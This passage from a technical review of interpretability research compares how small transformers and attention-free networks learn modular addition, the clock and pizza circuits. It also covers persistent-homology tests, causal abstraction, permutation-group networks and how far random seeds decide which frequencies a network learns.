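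The main text and appendix also differ on some figures. For the distance between the two attention types, the main text gives 0.0237 by largest activation and 0.0181 by centre of mass, both lower than in the table. The main text can be read as describing 703 networks in total, while the appendix specifies 703 of each design. One appendix lists 1,024 neurons per layer for all networks, but another lists 512 for these networks. These discrepancies don't change the order of the distances, but anyone repeating the experiment would first have to settle which width to use.

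### Counting holes layer by layer

A second test drops the assumption about phases and looks only at the shape of the cloud. Betti numbers count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and the cavities it encloses:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A finite set of points has no holes in the strict sense, so persistent homology joins points that are within a certain distance of each other, increases that distance step by step, and counts the holes that persist over a wide range of distances. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied it to networks with one, two and three layers of neurons, using 100 seeds for each kind.

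In the first layer, the adding networks and both transformers mostly had discs, and the concatenating networks had tori. From the second layer on, the transformers had either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating networks went directly from a torus to a circle. The two attention types gave almost the same counts at every depth, except that trainable attention gave fewer discs in the later layers.

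This is good evidence against a ring in the first layer but much weaker evidence about the logits, because the method does not reliably detect small holes. It classified some logits as discs, but in every case the team checked by hand, there was a hole too small for the method to detect. The counts of pieces and loops also don't measure thickness, so they can't distinguish a clock's logits, which form a thin ring, from a pizza's, which form a broad ring with a tiny hole. Both have one piece and one loop.

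The team proposes that all four designs approximate one map from the torus to the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

Substituting the coordinates of E_a and E_b gives the angle-sum formulas that the clock uses in its second step. On this view, every network approximates the clock's multiplication, and the designs differ in where and how they do it. The concatenating network comes closest, even though it has no attention. Its neurons keep the whole torus, and its logits form a nearly perfect circle. A network that passes through the disc can't compute the map exactly from one circle, because near-opposite pairs have already merged in the disc.

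### What the phases cannot show

The theorem assumes that first-layer neurons are simple. This assumption already rules out the clock, because no choice of phases turns cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) into cos(w(a+b) + φ). The case against the clock therefore depends on the evidence that the neurons are simple, which comes mainly from the replacement experiments of McCracken and colleagues.

The phase distributions add some support. A pure clock neuron, which computes cos(w(a+b) + φ), responds equally to all pairs with the same sum, so its largest activation would fall at an arbitrary place along a line of constant a+b. Networks full of such neurons could not have produced the observed concentration of peaks on the diagonal.

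A neuron that mixes both kinds of wave is harder to detect. Suppose its pre-activation is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) + β cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). For any positive β, all three cosines reach their maximum together at a point on the diagonal, so the neuron would look like an ordinary pizza neuron in the phase distribution even if β were large.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention are of this mixed type, carrying a second-order wave in a+b at the same frequency as their first-order waves. These neurons appear as faint patches away from the diagonal in the summed activations, and the other designs had no such patches. The team concludes that attention acts as a non-linear layer too weak to make all neurons second-order.

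Nanda and colleagues had found similar effects. In their main network, one head's attention to the first number rose and fell with frequency 35. Two of the four heads approximately computed second-order combinations of sines and cosines, and the other two mainly strengthened the embeddings. They also fitted second-order waves to most neurons' activations, but ReLU produces second-order waves even from a first-order pre-activation, so these fits are compatible with simple neurons. The result about the attention heads shows that attention multiplies, but not that the network depends on this multiplication.

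### The older measurements again

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance offer a way to look for effects that the phases miss. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity for every possible triple instead of a random 100, and distance irrelevance for every pair of inputs. They then compared the designs by the same kind of distance as before:

| Designs compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
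|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and trainable attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Trainable attention and concatenating | 1.236 | 1.099 |

These distances measure how easily two groups can be told apart, not how far apart their values are, so a small but very regular difference is enough to separate them. The adding networks are farther from constant attention than from trainable attention, although the team notes that their scores are more similar to those of constant attention.

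A value of 0.775 is a strong separation, and the team's table labels it a very strong difference. Part of it comes from the design, because constant attention forces gradient symmetricity towards 1. Networks with trainable attention could also have ended up near 1, but most evidently did not. Since the two groups have almost the same phases, unequal phases probably don't account for the whole gap. Input-dependent attention weights are the obvious candidate for the rest.

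Distance irrelevance separates the attention types much less. Networks with trainable attention covered a wide range between the adding and the concatenating designs, and overlapped substantially with constant attention. Many of them have logits that depend on a−b, as in the pizza circuit. This is the best evidence that trainable attention does not generally produce the clock's output pattern.

### Model B's logits

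Model B is still puzzling. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of its circles, accuracy was the same at every value of a−b. Yet the released clock network has a disc in its first layer, and information about opposite pairs is lost at the centre of a disc.

Small phase differences cannot explain this. At a typical difference of 11.5 degrees, the phase formula gives opposite numbers a factor of about 0.08 and equal numbers a factor of nearly 1. A companion circle at twice the frequency could even out the factor, but isolating a single circle removes any companion from the embedding.

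Attention itself could supply what is missing. In Zhong and colleagues' transformer, the weights that a head gives to the two positions add up to 1, so they can be written as ½ + s and ½ − s. The head then combines the two vectors into

½ (E_a + E_b) + s (E_a − E_b).

If s is zero, only the pizza's midpoint is left. If s varies with the inputs, the head also passes on a multiple of the difference between the vectors. With m and h again standing for half the sum and half the difference of the two angles, the coordinates of E_a − E_b are

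x = −2 sin h sin m and y = 2 sin h cos m.

The difference is longest for opposite numbers, where the midpoint vanishes. Attention scores can make s depend on x and y too, so the term s (E_a − E_b) can contain the products x², xy and y². Several heads together can combine these into

y² − x² = 4 sin² h · cos w(a+b) and −2xy = 4 sin² h · sin w(a+b).

These are the clock's two coordinates, multiplied by a factor that is zero for equal numbers and largest for opposite ones. The neurons' pizza circuit contributes |cos h| · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. If attention contributed sin² h · cos(w(a+b−c)) at the same scale, the combined factor |cos h| + sin² h would stay between 1 and 1.25 for every pair. The network would then have a disc in its first layer but logits very close to a clock's.

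Nobody has shown that Model B works this way, and the principal components of its neurons' inputs leave only 1 per cent of the variance for such a signal. If all of that were a second-order wave of this kind, and all neurons had output weights of the same size, opposite pairs would get about 27 per cent of the lead that equal pairs get, and a dependence on a−b should still be visible. The signal would have to come from a few neurons with unusually large output weights, from clusters other than f = 21, or through the skip connection that carries attention's output past the neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks made little use of that connection.

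The missing 1 per cent could matter for the pairs closest to being opposite. The disc is so small there that an evenly spread remainder of 1 per cent would have about seven times the disc's variance. The disc can therefore fit almost perfectly on average and still fail for the pairs on which clock and pizza differ. Replacing Model B's pre-activations with their best-fitting disc and measuring distance irrelevance again would settle the question. If it stayed near 0.85, the source would lie outside the neurons' inputs, and if it fell to the pizza's range, the small remainder would be responsible. McCracken and colleagues' replacement experiments checked accuracy, which several pizza circles can keep at 100 per cent without relying on attention.

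### Different training settings

The 703 networks also differ from Zhong and colleagues' networks in how they were trained:

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | AdamW | Adam |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 |
| Pairs per adjustment | all training pairs | 59 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 90% |

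The two weight-decay figures are not directly comparable, because AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, while the newer networks use a penalty that Adam rescales along with the rest of the gradient. Still, training pushed the newer networks towards small weights far less strongly. That could matter because Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a clock network and then fade. Weaker weight decay might leave networks at that early stage, when stronger decay would have moved them beyond it.

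Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used different settings for their two kinds of transformer, with a weight decay 25 times higher for trainable attention. Different settings would tend to make the two groups less alike, so this doesn't undermine the similarity they found. But the remaining differences, including the gap in gradient symmetricity, can't be attributed to attention alone. Training several hundred networks with trainable attention under Zhong and colleagues' original settings would show whether Model B is typical of them.

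### Later accounts of small transformers

Papers on related tasks have continued to describe networks with trainable attention as computing the clock. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained transformers on modular addition in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. They present the clock as the standard algorithm for such a network, though they note in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge in other set-ups. Removing the waves that their networks relied on cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. The same would happen to a network that used the pizza algorithm, so their conclusions do not depend on which of the two the networks use.

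*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock to multiplication. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable number g, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that places numbers on circles in the order of their exponents can therefore multiply by adding angles. The paper cites the clock and the pizza as separate solutions and mentions the proposal to unify them.

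*Assign and Add* (2026) comes closer to the disputed point by studying a small transformer that adds constants and variables whose values are given in the input. Attention selects the two numbers, and the matrices that carry the selected vectors and the neurons of the second layer then add them. This arrangement fits the disc better than it fits a clock in which the attention weights do the multiplying.

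### Clocks in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the strongest claim for clocks outside small networks. It studies three language models with six to eight billion parameters on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without a modulus. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

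In all three models, a number's internal representation was close to a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle of period 2 encodes whether the number is even. To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, inserted the fitted helix for a number from another sum, and measured how far the output moved towards the other sum's answer. In GPT-J, inserting the helix had nearly as much effect as inserting the model's full internal state.

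They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a+b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 only move information and 5 only write the answer to the output, so at most 4 of them take part in the addition.

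Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock because it produces a representation of a+b from representations of a and b. They use the term much more broadly than in the dispute about small transformers, where it means that attention multiplies coordinates. In GPT-J, neurons perform most of the computation. The earlier neurons respond mainly to waves in a and in b, and the later ones to waves in a+b. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes the same order in small transformers, with the pizza motif first and the clock motif later.

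Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the angle-sum formulas but could not isolate that step, and they cite the pizza as an example of the many solutions available even to a one-layer transformer. Pizza-like behaviour could be tested with sums such as 12 + 27. On the circle of period 10, numbers whose difference ends in 5 are exactly opposite each other, so averaging their vectors gives zero. If a model averages, that circle's contribution to the answer should fall to near zero for such sums.

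Researchers disagree about whether language models use one algorithm for addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the clock account with the view that correct answers come from a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that individual neurons implement. The periodic neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark found could count as evidence for either view, because a neuron that detects sums ending in 4 both implements a rule of thumb and forms part of a circular representation.

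*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hours, days and months. The model first computed an ordinary sum with the periodic features it uses for decimal numbers, then converted the result to the hour, day or month, rather than adding on a circle with 24, 7 or 12 places. A set of 28 neurons wrote to the periodic features, and the model used the same addition mechanism for all three kinds of question.

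## When do two networks count as running the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas follow one scheme, though they describe the circuits themselves as "very different". Zhong and colleagues argue for two algorithms but note that both kinds of network combine several circles to make up for each circle's errors. The two groups disagree partly about how much two procedures must have in common to count as one algorithm, and further measurements of Models A and B cannot settle that question.

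### No general definition

Computer scientists face the same question about ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder. For 59 and 17, it goes through the pairs (17, 8) and (8, 1) and takes three divisions. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger instead of dividing, and needs 12 subtractions for the same pair. It is slower, but a child who can't yet divide could use it. Most mathematicians would still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. On a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, the two versions can become the same program.

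Blass and colleagues conclude that the right standard for calling two algorithms the same depends on its purpose. Someone fitting a program onto a small device may treat two versions as different because one needs more memory, while a mathematician extending the idea behind them may treat them as the same. Similarly, someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong has good reason to treat the clock and the pizza as different, but someone asking whether lessons from one design carry over to another may count them as the same if they share a general plan.

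Changes that each seem minor can also add up to a different algorithm. To sort a pile of exam papers, a teacher might split it into small stacks, sort each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merge the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all, so gradually enlarging the stacks turns one algorithm into the other.

A similar chain links the pizza formula to the clock formula as the phase differences ε of simple neurons spread round the circle, with no natural place to draw a line between the two output patterns. But the chain doesn't lead to a network whose attention multiplies the inputs before any neuron acts, so there may still be a boundary between the mechanisms.

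### Six standards

The table applies six standards to the ideal formulas and to the trained networks. The last row compares constant-attention networks with trainable-attention networks in general, because measuring growth requires more than one modulus.

| Standard | Ideal clock and pizza | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Same: the pizza's extra factor is equal for all 59 candidates | Same: Models A and B both reach full accuracy |
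| Same logits up to scale | Different: the factor varies with a−b, so no single scale fits all pairs | Different: distance irrelevance is 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B |
| Same intermediate representations | Different: the clock's points form a ring, the pizza's fill a disc | Nearly the same: a disc explains over 99% of the variance in the first-layer cluster examined in each model |
| Same operations | Different: the clock multiplies, the pizza takes absolute values | Undecided: nobody has traced how Model B's logits lose their dependence on a−b |
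| Same response to changed internal values | Different: only the pizza's logits change if one circle's point comes from another pair with the same sum | Different: with three circles left, Model A answers 91.4% of pairs correctly and Model B 100% |
| Same growth in resources | Not shown: the proof that a logarithmic number of frequencies suffices uses the clock formula | Same: the number of frequencies follows nearly identical logarithmic curves |

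Two networks can give the same answers without running the same algorithm, since one could have memorized the addition table. Resource needs that grow at the same rate are also weak evidence. Mergesort and heapsort both take time proportional to n log n to sort n items, but they are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues also compare only the number of frequencies, and leave open how many neurons each frequency needs.

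Whether a clock and a pizza have the same logits "up to scale" depends on what scaling is allowed. If each pair of inputs may have its own scale, the logits are identical when each network uses one circle. With several circles they differ, because each circle has its own factor for a given pair and a single scale can't cancel them all.

How similar two networks' representations are depends on which layers are compared. The studies that *Beyond Neural Collapse* reviews found circles in both the embeddings and the weights of the last layer, so neither can be used to tell a clock from a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look between the two, at the first layer, and infer from equivalent representations there that networks with constant and trainable attention implement the same algorithm. That inference also needs evidence about what the later layers do, as Yip and colleagues' pizza network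 with clock-like logits shows.

The operations of ordinary programs can be compared exactly. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record what a program does as it runs, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. A neural network also produces a trace, but it consists of weighted sums, attention weights and ReLU outputs. Calling some combination of these "multiplication" or "absolute value" is already an interpretation, just as calling a series of subtractions "division" is.

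### The case for a coarse standard

McCracken and colleagues defend their standard by comparison with breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all the neighbours of those, and so on. One programmer may store the points still to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled machine code can differ considerably, but both programs carry out breadth-first search. McCracken and colleagues call this kind of general template an abstract algorithm, and regard clocks and pizzas as different implementations of one.

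A template like this is useful if it applies to cases that a detailed description would miss. For example, the number of frequencies grows logarithmically in networks both with and without attention. A researcher who described each network only by its own weights would have no reason to expect this.

The choice between a linked list and a queue doesn't affect the search. Both programs find the same points in the same order of distance. If the programmer uses a stack instead, which returns the most recently stored point first, the program follows one path as far as it can before trying another. Programmers call this depth-first search and treat it as a different algorithm, although little of the code has changed.

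Replacing a clock with a pizza has consequences of this second sort, because each circle then has blind spots, and someone who knew only the common template could not predict which input pairs they affect. The template can still be correct, but it omits the property that matters most for explaining a pizza's mistakes.

### Testing by changing internal values

A stricter test is whether the network responds to interventions as the proposed algorithm would. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) develops this idea into a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are systems of variables in which some determine others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a map between their states under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding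 part of the network.

A common test of such a map has three steps.

1. Run the network on two different inputs and record the activations of one layer in each run.

2. In the first run, replace the part of the layer that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables with its value from the second run.

3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same replacement.

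The share of cases in which the answers agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Clocks and pizzas should respond differently to such a replacement. The pairs (45, 19) and (2, 3) both have the answer 5. In a clock, both pairs give the same point on the ring at f = 17, so exchanging them changes nothing. In a pizza, the midpoint for (45, 19) is close to the centre and the midpoint for (2, 3) is much further out. Replacing the first midpoint with the second raises that circle's contribution to the logit of 5 from 0.03 to 0.62. The highest-scoring candidate is still 5, so the difference between a pizza and a clock shows up in the logits but not in the answer.

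A network can therefore have several valid abstractions, and causal abstraction alone doesn't determine which level of detail to use. If only the answer counts, an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the sum, can describe both networks, while an algorithm that also tracks the distance between the inputs describes only the pizza network. In practice, the match is also a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues allow for graded faithfulness, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as a search for approximate abstractions, which relax the criteria for a match.

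A more serious difficulty is that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), assuming, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in each layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then work out the input from the activations and compute whatever value the algorithm requires, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

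Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. Later in training, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

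In modular addition, an unrestricted map would turn a pizza circuit into a clock circuit. With p = 59, there are 1,770 unordered pairs of inputs, and each has its own midpoint on the disc. A lookup table could map each midpoint to the position of that pair's sum on the clock's ring. If such maps were allowed, Model A would count as implementing the clock.

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the map must be linear, meaning that it can only form weighted sums. Even then, whether the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm depends on the layer. Before the neurons act, the restriction to linear maps separates the two. Over all pairs, the coordinates of the midpoint are uncorrelated with cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), so the best linear map from the disc to the ring explains none of the variance. After the neurons act, the difference is much smaller, since a linear map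 from the neurons of one ideal pizza circle can explain 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the variance in the clock's coordinates.

Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the right restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. The paper cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable. The pizza's disc is a simple example of the problem because no linear map can recover the sum from it, but the neurons can.

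### Three accounts of permutation networks

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects, and five objects have 120 possible permutations. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation equivalent to performing one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

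Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks through representations, which are sets of matrices that multiply the way the permutations combine. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them with its ReLU neurons, and scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

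They had considerable evidence. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the 120 logits. When they kept only this part of the logits, the error on unseen pairs fell by 70 per cent. They also found the matrix entries in the embeddings and reported finding the entries of the product in the neurons' outputs.

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responds almost identically to all the permutations in a coset, such as all those that put a given object in a given position. In a typical neuron, the contributions from the two inputs cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a certain coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and position, are enough to identify a permutation of five objects.

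Most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the matrix score, so the logits could match the matrix account's predictions even if the network never multiplied matrices. They found no sign of the multiplication, except for a simple representation that records only whether a permutation is even or odd. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the error fell. This would be expected if the neurons test whether two contributions cancel, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

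In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. In one important case, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which trade places just as the five objects do. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit a single representation and are constant on cosets, two properties that the earlier accounts had described separately.

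The new account also specifies how the neurons work together, with one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set. This explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' results, networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The more common one has a set of 5 vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one has a set of 10 and needs at least 100.

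### How Wu and colleagues tested their account

Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation can only produce a low minimum.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the trained network.

2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the idealized network. Because of its symmetry, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.

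3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.

4. Count the pairs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

Trying every pair also gives the accuracy, but it requires no understanding and takes longer. A good explanation should produce a figure close to the true accuracy in less time. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and the program took 0.75. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

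In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account, such as missing neurons for some pairs of vectors. Yet all the networks they examined had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had reported. A property can therefore be present in every network and still leave half of them unexplained, which is a reason for caution about approximate cosets too.

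Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Failing such tests can count strongly against an explanation, but passing them is weaker support. A high guaranteed accuracy is strong support, while a low one may only mean that step 3 was too pessimistic. The coset program's failure therefore does not refute the coset account, but it does show that the account, as formulated, was too loose to guarantee any network's accuracy.

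This history complicates McCracken and colleagues' use of permutation networks. They cite the coset result to refute the matrix account and to support their conjecture about cosets in all groups. In Wu and colleagues' account, however, cosets and representations are two aspects of one structure, and neither is a complete explanation without a description of how the neurons fit together.

The aCRT isn't specific enough for a comparable test of clocks and pizzas, because it allows too many arrangements of phases to determine an idealized network. The formula for simple neurons is specific enough. A program could build an idealized network by keeping each neuron's measured frequency, size and input phases, setting its output phase to φ + ψ, and discarding everything else. It would then calculate the right answer's smallest lead in the idealized network and bound the difference between that network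 and the real one. Strong guarantees for networks of both attention types would show that one explanation covers them, with ε as the only difference between a clock-like and a pizza-like output. If multiplication by attention is essential in Model B, the program should fail there. The bounds would have to be much tighter than those Yip and colleagues obtained.

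## How much of the outcome depends on the random seed?

Model A and Model B each came from a single training run. They differ in their attention, but each run also depended on its random seed, which determines the initial weights and usually the choice of training pairs. Comparing the two models therefore cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of the seed. The experimenter chooses the other settings, including the attention rate, width, weight decay and whether the network adds or concatenates its embeddings.

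Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, networks trained in the same way all arrive at the same solution, so understanding one network means understanding them all. Under weak universality, the solutions belong to one family, and chance determines which member of the family each network learns. A researcher then knows what kinds of parts to look for, but must examine each network to find out which ones it has. Both versions can be true of the same networks, because chance may affect some features and not others.

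### What the attention sweep shows about chance

Zhong and colleagues drew new settings for every run in their sweep, so the seed and the settings changed together. The boundary they found shows how the settings affect the odds of clock or pizza, but not how often two runs with the same settings would learn different algorithms. The same problem affects the finding that about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings. The paper's abstract lists initial weights among the causes of different algorithms, but the sweep does not isolate their effect.

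The sweep's raw results could still be used to estimate the seed's effect. Runs with almost the same attention rate and width differ mainly in their seed, so the scatter of their scores around a smooth trend would roughly measure that effect. The paper does not report this calculation.

In some smaller experiments, the team trained each of its attention-free designs repeatedly, changing only the seed. The concatenating design tended to learn non-circular embeddings, but not in every run, so the seed determined whether they appeared in a given run. Distance irrelevance differed so much between the designs that the choice of design evidently mattered more than the seed.

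It took several tries to get a pizza with full attention, which also suggests that the outcome depends on the seed. But the paper does not report what happened in the other tries. They may have produced clocks, or networks without circular embeddings.

### Which frequencies a network learns

For a prime modulus, a symmetry argument shows that a network is equally likely to learn any frequency, whatever the attention rate, width or weight decay. Suppose each number is relabelled by doubling it modulo 59, so that 1 becomes 2 and 30 becomes 1. The task is unchanged, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but a circle with frequency 3 in the new labels has frequency 6 in the old ones. Random initial weights and randomly chosen training pairs favour neither set of labels, so the two frequencies must be equally likely. Multiplying by other numbers links frequency 3 to the rest of the 29 frequencies in the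 same way.

McCracken and colleagues found an even spread of frequencies at modulus 89, which was inevitable because 89 is prime. The result confirms that the experiment worked, but gives no evidence about how networks add.

If a network uses four of the 29 frequencies, there are 23,751 possible sets. If two networks' sets are drawn independently, with every set equally likely, they have no frequency in common 53 per cent of the time. Many of the sets differ only by a relabelling, but counting those as the same still leaves 819 kinds of four-frequency network.

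Networks learn some of these sets more often than others. At p = 91, McCracken and colleagues found that networks without attention were less likely to learn frequencies 1 and 4 if they had learned frequency 2. A circle and its double combine poorly because numbers that are neighbours on one are still close together on the other. With p = 59 and the clock formula, frequencies 17 and 34 give the right answer a lead of only 0.028, compared with 0.14 for frequencies 17 and 3. Model A's companion circles are an exception because they covered blind spots that a concatenating network does not have.

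With a composite modulus, the symmetry argument leaves more room for preferences. Relabelling works only with multipliers that share no factor with the modulus, because other multipliers would give several numbers the same label. At p = 66, this divides the frequencies into seven classes:

| Largest factor shared with 66 | Frequencies | Slots on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | 66 |
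| 2 | 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 33 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 22 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 22 | 22 | 3 |
| 33 | 33 | 2 |

Networks must be equally likely to learn any frequency in the same row, but they can learn frequencies from one row more often than from another. Every row except the top one gives exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues found the preference for exact cosets at p = 66 in every architecture, across 5,000 networks with one or four layers of neurons and a fixed learning rate and weight decay. In a separate set of 500 seeds per architecture, networks that learned frequency 22 or 33 used substantially fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies. This may be because these frequencies have only two or three positions on the circle to distinguish. But other exact cosets did not bring the same reduction, and the team leaves the reason open.

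The modulus can therefore make some classes of frequency more likely, and the seed determines which frequencies from those classes the network uses. This is weak universality, in which a researcher can expect circles in every network that learns this way but cannot predict their frequencies.

### Why some circles survive

Although all frequencies have the same chance over many seeds, the initial weights favour some of them in any one run. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the circles to species competing for limited resources. Its networks concatenate 128-dimensional embeddings and pass them through two layers of 100 neurons.

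If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, weighted sums of its random initial coordinates can produce a perfect circle of any of the 29 frequencies. To check that networks can use these circles, the team froze the embeddings at their random initial values and trained only the layers of neurons. The error on unseen pairs was much lower when the embedding had more than 59 dimensions than when it had slightly fewer.

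To measure the strength of a circle, Ding and colleagues used the Fourier transform of the embedding table:

F = Σ e^(−iwa) E_a, summed over all numbers a, with signal ‖F‖².

If the initial embeddings are independent normal draws, the signals of the 29 frequencies vary by about 1/√128, or 9 per cent, around their average. The strongest typically starts only about 18 per cent above the average. By the end of training, three to five frequencies have large signals and the rest have shrunk almost to nothing.

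To separate the effect of the initial embedding table from the seed's other effects, the team took ten initial tables and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other initial weights and the training pairs. A frequency's initial signal correlated strongly (0.85) with the share of runs in which it survived. But the same frequencies did not always survive from the same table, so the other random choices also affected the outcome.

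A correlation alone would not show that a frequency's initial signal affects its survival, so Ding and colleagues changed the signal directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one they made much weaker rarely did. They also built tables in which only two frequencies had an appreciable signal. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when the two were closer in strength. But training sometimes revived a frequency that had started with almost no signal.

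A circle's early growth also helps to predict its survival. A simple classifier that used the initial signal and the growth at the fourth training step separated survivors from losers with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But unless the team tested it on equal numbers of survivors and losers, this is no better than predicting that every frequency will die, which is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time if three to five of 29 frequencies survive.

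The circles also affect each other's growth. The networks could not solve the task with one circle, still had a high error with two, and brought the error close to zero with three. Linear differential equations, in which the growth of each circle depends on the current signals, described the training well. In the fitted equations, some pairs of circles helped each other grow and others held each other back. How well a frequency grows therefore depends partly on which other frequencies the seed has made strong.

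In Wang and colleagues' approximation of early training, the initial weights also play a large role. Neither study used a model with attention, so we don't yet know whether circles compete in the same way in a transformer.

### How many frequencies

The seed affects how many frequencies a network uses much less than which ones. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained with different seeds used three to five frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues report low standard deviations for their average counts. With fixed settings, changing the seed usually changes the count by only one or two, so the evidence on counts comes close to strong universality.

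Settings can change the average number of surviving circles, sometimes in opposite directions. Ding and colleagues found more surviving circles as they enlarged the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. McCracken and colleagues found fewer as they increased the number of neurons from 128 to about 8,000. Zhong and colleagues increased both together in their sweep, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

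### Phases and the dependence on a−b

Adding the embeddings forces the phases for a and b to be equal, whatever the seed. In the other designs the seed could affect the phases, but across hundreds of seeds they stayed nearly equal in transformers and widely scattered in concatenating networks. Whether the phases align therefore depends mainly on how the inputs reach the neurons, and for a given design the result is close to strong universality.

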